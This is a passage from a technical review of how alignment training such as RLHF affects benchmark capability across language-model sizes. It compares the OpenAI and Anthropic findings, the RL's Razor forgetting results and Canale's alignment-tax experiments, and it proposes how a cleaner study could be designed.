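| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% |
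| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% |

On MMLU, all four models ended close to the score expected from random guessing. The smallest had started only about 2 points above that level, so its score had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues offered the larger models' higher starting scores as a possible explanation.

The RACE trend reverses if the loss is measured as a share of each model's initial margin over guessing. By the end of training, the 1.1B model had lost 81 percent of that margin, the two middle sizes just over 70 percent, and the 7.1B model 66 percent. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models forget more. It also tested only one order of tasks. The study suggests that models with 70 billion parameters or more might need smaller changes to learn the same tasks.

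OpenAI's zero-shot reading scores show a similar pattern. On both SQuADv2 and DROP, the three base models had well-separated scores, but after plain PPO they were within 4 points of each other. If training brings models of different sizes to about the same score, the one that started highest loses the most, both in points and as a share of its starting score. For example, if two models score 52 and 64 and both end at 45, the first loses 13 percent of its score and the second loses 30 percent.

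That describes the pattern but doesn't show whether it came from the wording of the replies or a real loss of reading ability. The pattern also appears only in those two tests. On HellaSwag, the largest model was still far ahead after plain PPO, and in translation the 6B model ended slightly ahead of the 175B model and well ahead of the smallest.

Starting scores should have pushed Anthropic's results in the same direction as OpenAI's, toward larger losses in larger models, because Anthropic's large models had more to lose and its smallest were probably scoring close to chance on several tests. But Anthropic found the losses in its small models, so whatever protected the large ones must have outweighed the effect of starting scores.

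### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

Anthropic also skipped the supervised stage, which would matter if supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that already follows instructions. The researchers trained it on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and checked for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. The reinforcement learning gave a reward only for success and had no KL penalty.

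"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised training, they fell substantially. The drop was largest in the mathematics experiment, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks.

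The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. They illustrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd and may answer with any digit of the correct parity. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives 60 percent probability to 4, 20 percent to 8 and 20 percent to 9. Reinforcement learning can remove the 9 and keep the ratio of 4 to 8, which raises them to 75 and 25 percent. If the training labels call every even digit 0, supervised training has to move the network to an answer it almost never gave. Both networks would be fully accurate, but the supervised one would have changed much more.

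In this small network, the KL divergence from the original explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in the language models. Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least change from the original network. It caused about the same amount when it used the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning.

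In another 2025 paper, Lai and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but attributed it to learning from wrong answers, which supervised examples don't include. *RL's Razor* tested reinforcement learning without wrong answers, found that it still kept the model close to the original, and concluded that the benefit comes from training on the model's own current answers.

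This suggests that Anthropic avoided some forgetting by leaving out human-written answers. Context distillation, which it used instead, may also help explain its size trend. Models of every size learned to reproduce the 52B model's predictions, which probably changed the smaller ones more. If a larger change causes more forgetting, the small models would have lost more before reinforcement learning began. This explanation is an inference from the two recipes, and the Lambada results of Askell and colleagues don't support it, since they didn't depend significantly on size.

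The supervised stage explains OpenAI's trend poorly, because it was short and apparently did not lower reading scores at 1.3B. Earlier instruction training may even protect a model against losses. Luo and colleagues found that Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, lost about half as much on MMLU as LLaMA did, although BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM, the model it came from.

On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 175B model lost about three times as much after PPO as the published SFT model of that size. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more damage than SFT, though this doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, because OpenAI's models didn't reach the same performance on the new task. A reward model's score can keep rising as a reply moves further from the original style, unlike the score for a mathematics problem, which can't rise once the answer is correct. The language experiments in *RL's Razor*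 used a single 3B model, so they don't show whether the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on size.

### Capability loss at equal alignment gain

A comparison across sizes also has to account for how much each model gained from the training. Suppose the same recipe raises a small model's win rate over its base version from 50 to 60 percent and lowers its benchmark score by 3 points, while a large model reaches 80 percent and loses 6 points. If an earlier checkpoint of the large model reached 60 percent with a loss of 1 point, then the large model lost less for the same improvement, even though its loss at the end of training was larger.

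Canale defines the capability cost of alignment as the capability a model loses when training brings it to a fixed safety target. Researchers can measure this loss in points on a fixed set of tests or as an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. If an aligned model scores like a base model from the same family that was trained with half the compute, the loss is half the compute. The measure must allow negative values, since some models improve.

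Canale looked for papers that directly measure how the burden of reaching a fixed safety target changes with model size and found none. Most published comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family. On the alignment tax, Canale's survey lists Anthropic's findings and the weight-averaging experiments of Lin and colleagues, but no result in which the tax grows with size. It concludes that the tax shrinks with scale within the families studied. It cites InstructGPT to show that regressions occur but doesn't consider how they varied across the three model sizes, so it omits the main evidence against this conclusion.

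Canale's own experiments measure how much training a model needs to reach a target, not how much capability it loses. They use seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and use MMLU only to check that scores stayed within 2 points of their starting values. The training adjusted small added components and involved no RLHF. The one hint about capability is that the smallest model lost ability during the corrections for false answers and for risky stated preferences, and it met the target within the MMLU limit in only one of six runs.

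These experiments also show that a size trend based on single runs can mislead. In the first 72B run on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, the model seemed to need far more training than the 32B model. But two more 72B runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14B and 32B models needed. The capability losses OpenAI reported at 175B also come from one run.

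The choice of target matters too. Before correction, the share of false answers fell from 53 percent in the smallest model to 12 percent in the largest, so the largest was already close to the 10 percent target. To reach that target, a model ten times the size needed only about 1.2 times the training compute. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate of false answers, the compute needed rose to about 3.7 times. A study of capability loss would therefore have to report both a fixed target and a fixed improvement.

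To settle the 2022 disagreement, researchers could apply the same RLHF recipe to base models of different sizes from one family. Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100. The range would have to run from about 1 billion to more than 100 billion parameters to include the sizes on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. The researchers would save checkpoints throughout training, have the same judges rate each one, and compare benchmark losses at equal ratings. They would need written and multiple-choice tests, with and without examples, and a control for reply length. Repeating the series with a small and a large reward model, and with and without supervised fine-tuning, would show whether either choice changes the trend.

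Testing a wide range of model sizes matters because the total loss can combine parts that change with size in different ways. Suppose forgetting lowers scores by 6 points at 1 billion parameters and this loss shrinks with the square root of size, while another loss, such as harm from a reward model that is too small, is 1 point there and grows as size to the power 0.4. The total is 6.4 points at 1.3B, 4.5 at 6B and 8.3 at 175B, which resembles OpenAI's few-shot averages of 6.6, 4.8 and 10.5. Without the growing part, the loss would shrink from 5.3 points to 2.4 and then 0.5, which is closer to what Anthropic found. These numbers are invented, and many other curves would fit three points equally well, but they show that both companies could have measured correctly.

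The measurements would also have to be precise. Canale calculates that estimating the exponent of a burden's growth with model size to within 0.1, using five to eight sizes, requires measuring the burden at each size to within about 11 to 19 percent. For a benchmark loss of 5 points, that is a margin of half a point to one point. Many common tests have about that much sampling error, before counting variation between training runs.
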